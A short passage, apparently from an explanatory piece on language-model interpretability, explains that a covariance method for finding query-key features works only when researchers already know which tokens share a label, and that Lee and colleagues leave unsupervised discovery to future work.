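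The covariance method finds only what researchers know how to vary, so they must already know which tokens share a label. They know this for a prompt about boxes because they wrote it. In an ordinary story, a name, a job title and a pronoun may share a label without any annotation showing it. Lee and colleagues leave finding query-key features without such supervision to future work.
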